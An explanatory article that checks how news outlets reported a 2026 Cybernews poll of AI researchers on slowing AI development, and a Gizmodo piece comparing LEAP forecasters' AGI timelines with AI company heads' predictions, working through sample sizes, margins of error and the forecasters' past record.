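The wording of the question changed this claim most. The corrected version is more accurate, but few people would take comfort in knowing that humanity might survive with no say in its future.

### Almost 40%, or more than half

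Two reports gave different figures from the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. In October 2026 Playtech reported that almost 40% of AI researchers wanted the development of advanced systems to slow down. On 7 November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the claim |
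|---|---|---|
| Who answered? | People who had worked on at least one AI paper; no figure for how many Cybernews approached | The percentages describe the respondents, and perhaps nobody else |
| What was the question? | The best pace for the most advanced AI, with "slower" and "temporary halt" as separate answers | Explains the two headlines |
| How have their forecasts fared? | Not relevant, because a preference can't come true or fail to | None |
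| How old is the opinion? | One month when Sandle reported it | Current, but from an unusual month |
| Does their knowledge cover the risk? | They know AI better than they know what a slowdown would do | Limits its value as policy advice |
| What do they stand to gain or lose? | Unclear without knowing their employers | Unknown |
| How far should it move the reader? | Far enough to accept that many researchers want a slowdown | "Most researchers" remains unproven |

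Playtech gave the shares as 39.2% for slowing down, 15.7% for a temporary halt and 25.5% for keeping the present pace. All three fit a total of 102 people and none fits 103, since 40 out of 103 is 38.8% and 41 is 39.8%, so one person evidently skipped the question. The counts must then be 40 for slowing down, 16 for a halt and 26 for the present pace, which leaves 20 who wanted something else or had no opinion.

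Playtech's headline figure was the 40 people, while Sandle's "more than half" adds the 16, for a total of 54.9%. Both are correct, though "stopping" sounds more final than the temporary halt the 16 chose. Alliancy avoided the problem by reporting that more than one researcher in two wanted to ease off and then giving the two shares separately.

Whether 56 out of 102 shows a majority among AI researchers is another matter. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is

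1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share and n is the number of answers. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.549 × 0.451 ÷ 102), or 9.7 percentage points, so the true share could easily lie anywhere from 45% to 65%. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would not establish a majority, which would have vanished if five of the 56 had answered differently. Playtech's 39.2% has a similar margin and could stand for anything from 30% to 49%.

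The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and nothing in either Playtech's or Alliancy's account suggests that Cybernews drew names at random. Cybernews ran the poll online from 1 to 9 October among people who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. Neither outlet reported how Cybernews found these people or how many didn't respond. If most didn't, non-response bias could shift the result by far more than 10 points, as it could in ESPAI. Location may matter too, because 45 of the 103 respondents were from Europe and only 22 from North America, where many of the companies that would have to slow down are based.

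The margin doesn't account for the poll's timing either. The poll opened about three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reported that the heads of both leading companies had responded within days. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for slower development. These events may have changed some researchers' minds, or they may have made those who already wanted a slowdown more eager to answer the poll.

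Comparing the poll with older surveys doesn't settle the matter. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 34% of respondents preferred slower progress, but the Cybernews result doesn't necessarily show a large rise in less than two years, because ESPAI asked about AI progress as a whole. A researcher could want faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to the most powerful general systems, and so answer "faster" to ESPAI and "halt" to Cybernews. The four in ten that Tech Brew (2025) reported from the London survey had only rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, so that result isn't comparable to Playtech's figure, though the numbers are close.

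According to Sandle's headline, the researchers are sounding the alarm over self-improving systems, which were the subject of a different question. Playtech reported that 30.4% found it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, for a total of 65 people out of 102. But someone can call a risk plausible without thinking it likely. Fewer than half of the sample gave an AI catastrophe this century a chance of 10% or more, so some of the 65 must have given a lower chance or declined to give a number.

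> In a small online poll in October 2026, 56 of 102 AI researchers wanted to slow or temporarily halt development of the most advanced AI.

The two headlines differ because of simple addition. Who answered the survey matters far more to how the figures should be read, because without knowing how Cybernews recruited its respondents, nobody can say whether either figure holds for the field.

### Experts who disagree with Big Tech

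In November 2025, Gizmodo published *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The article quoted predictions by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Altman. Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman predicted that AGI would probably arrive before the end of President Trump's term. The article then reported that LEAP's experts gave the companies' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

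| Question | Answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered? | LEAP's experts, including 20 people from five leading AI companies | "Experts" and "Big Tech" overlap |
| What was the question? | What share of the panel will say in 2030 that progress was rapid | 23% is not a probability |
| How have their forecasts fared? | Too slow on AI's abilities, better on the economy | Weakens the reassurance |
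| How old is the opinion? | Summer 2025, with newer answers from spring 2026 | The disagreement has lasted |
| Does their knowledge cover the risk? | The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists | Strengthens the claim about social effects |
| What do they stand to gain or lose? | Company heads gain more from bold predictions than most panelists lose by doubting them | Strengthens it slightly |
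| How far should it move the reader? | Some way towards later dates, and hardly at all on danger | Not a reason to stop worrying |

Gizmodo took the 23% from the first version of LEAP's paper, before it was corrected to describe the figure as a forecast of the panel's votes. The headline may still be right without the number. Suppose the average expert expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happened and 10% to choose it otherwise. A predicted share of 23% then implies that the expert gave rapid progress a probability of about 16%. If the expert expected 70% and 0% instead, the probability is 33%. For it to reach 50%, the expert would have to expect at most 46% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if rapid progress happened. That is hard to believe, so the average expert probably doubted that progress would be rapid.

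The article also used "superintelligence" and "AGI" for the same thing, and treated LEAP's rapid scenario as a description of it. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer by itself. Many people use "AGI" to mean roughly a system that outperforms most professionals at their jobs, and such a system could exist without doing either. Correcting the definition may therefore narrow the disagreement Gizmodo reported. Correcting the deadline widens it, because LEAP's scenario ran to the end of 2030, while Amodei's and Altman's dates were earlier. Anyone who doubts that AI will reach that level by 2030 must doubt even more that it will by 2027.

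Gizmodo also gave a reason for caution near the end of its article. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI did so in July 2025. LEAP's experts have since also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, where AI passed their forecast for 2030 about four years early.

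The companies' record is also mixed. Elon Musk's prediction of superhuman AI by the end of 2025, also in the article, proved wrong within weeks. Amodei's deadline is still a year away.

The experts whose reasons Gizmodo quoted were mostly talking about how fast society can absorb AI. One wrote that "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years", and another expected bottlenecks in parts of the economy that AI had not yet mastered. Forecasts of small economic effects have held up well so far, but someone could accept both arguments and still expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. The article is therefore better evidence about how soon AI will transform hospitals and offices than about how soon it will become superintelligent.

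Newer answers from the same panel support the headline better than the 23% did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 round, which asked for actual probabilities, the median expert's answers implied a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s, about three decades after the company heads' dates. But the panel answered before that autumn's mathematical results from AI and METR's report on Anthropic, so its views may have changed since. Some specialists, including the AI Futures Project's forecasters, now agree with the companies.

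An expert who expects AGI in 2055 may still expect it to go badly, so the article is not reassuring about the danger. Gizmodo mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100,000 others had signed a statement against developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Ten months later, the article that Insider.gr carried rated the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys above any other known attempt at forecasting AI. Its own conclusion was that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds that it will are worryingly high.

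In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel expected AGI to arrive decades later than the heads of the leading AI companies did, but the panel had already underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow.

Checking the question ruled out the 23% figure but did not overturn the headline. The experts' forecasting record did more to change how the article should be read. In November 2025, a reader could reasonably have treated the panel's doubts as a correction to company hype. Anyone who uses the same article today to argue that there is plenty of time has to explain why a panel whose forecasts about mathematics were off by years should be right about AGI.
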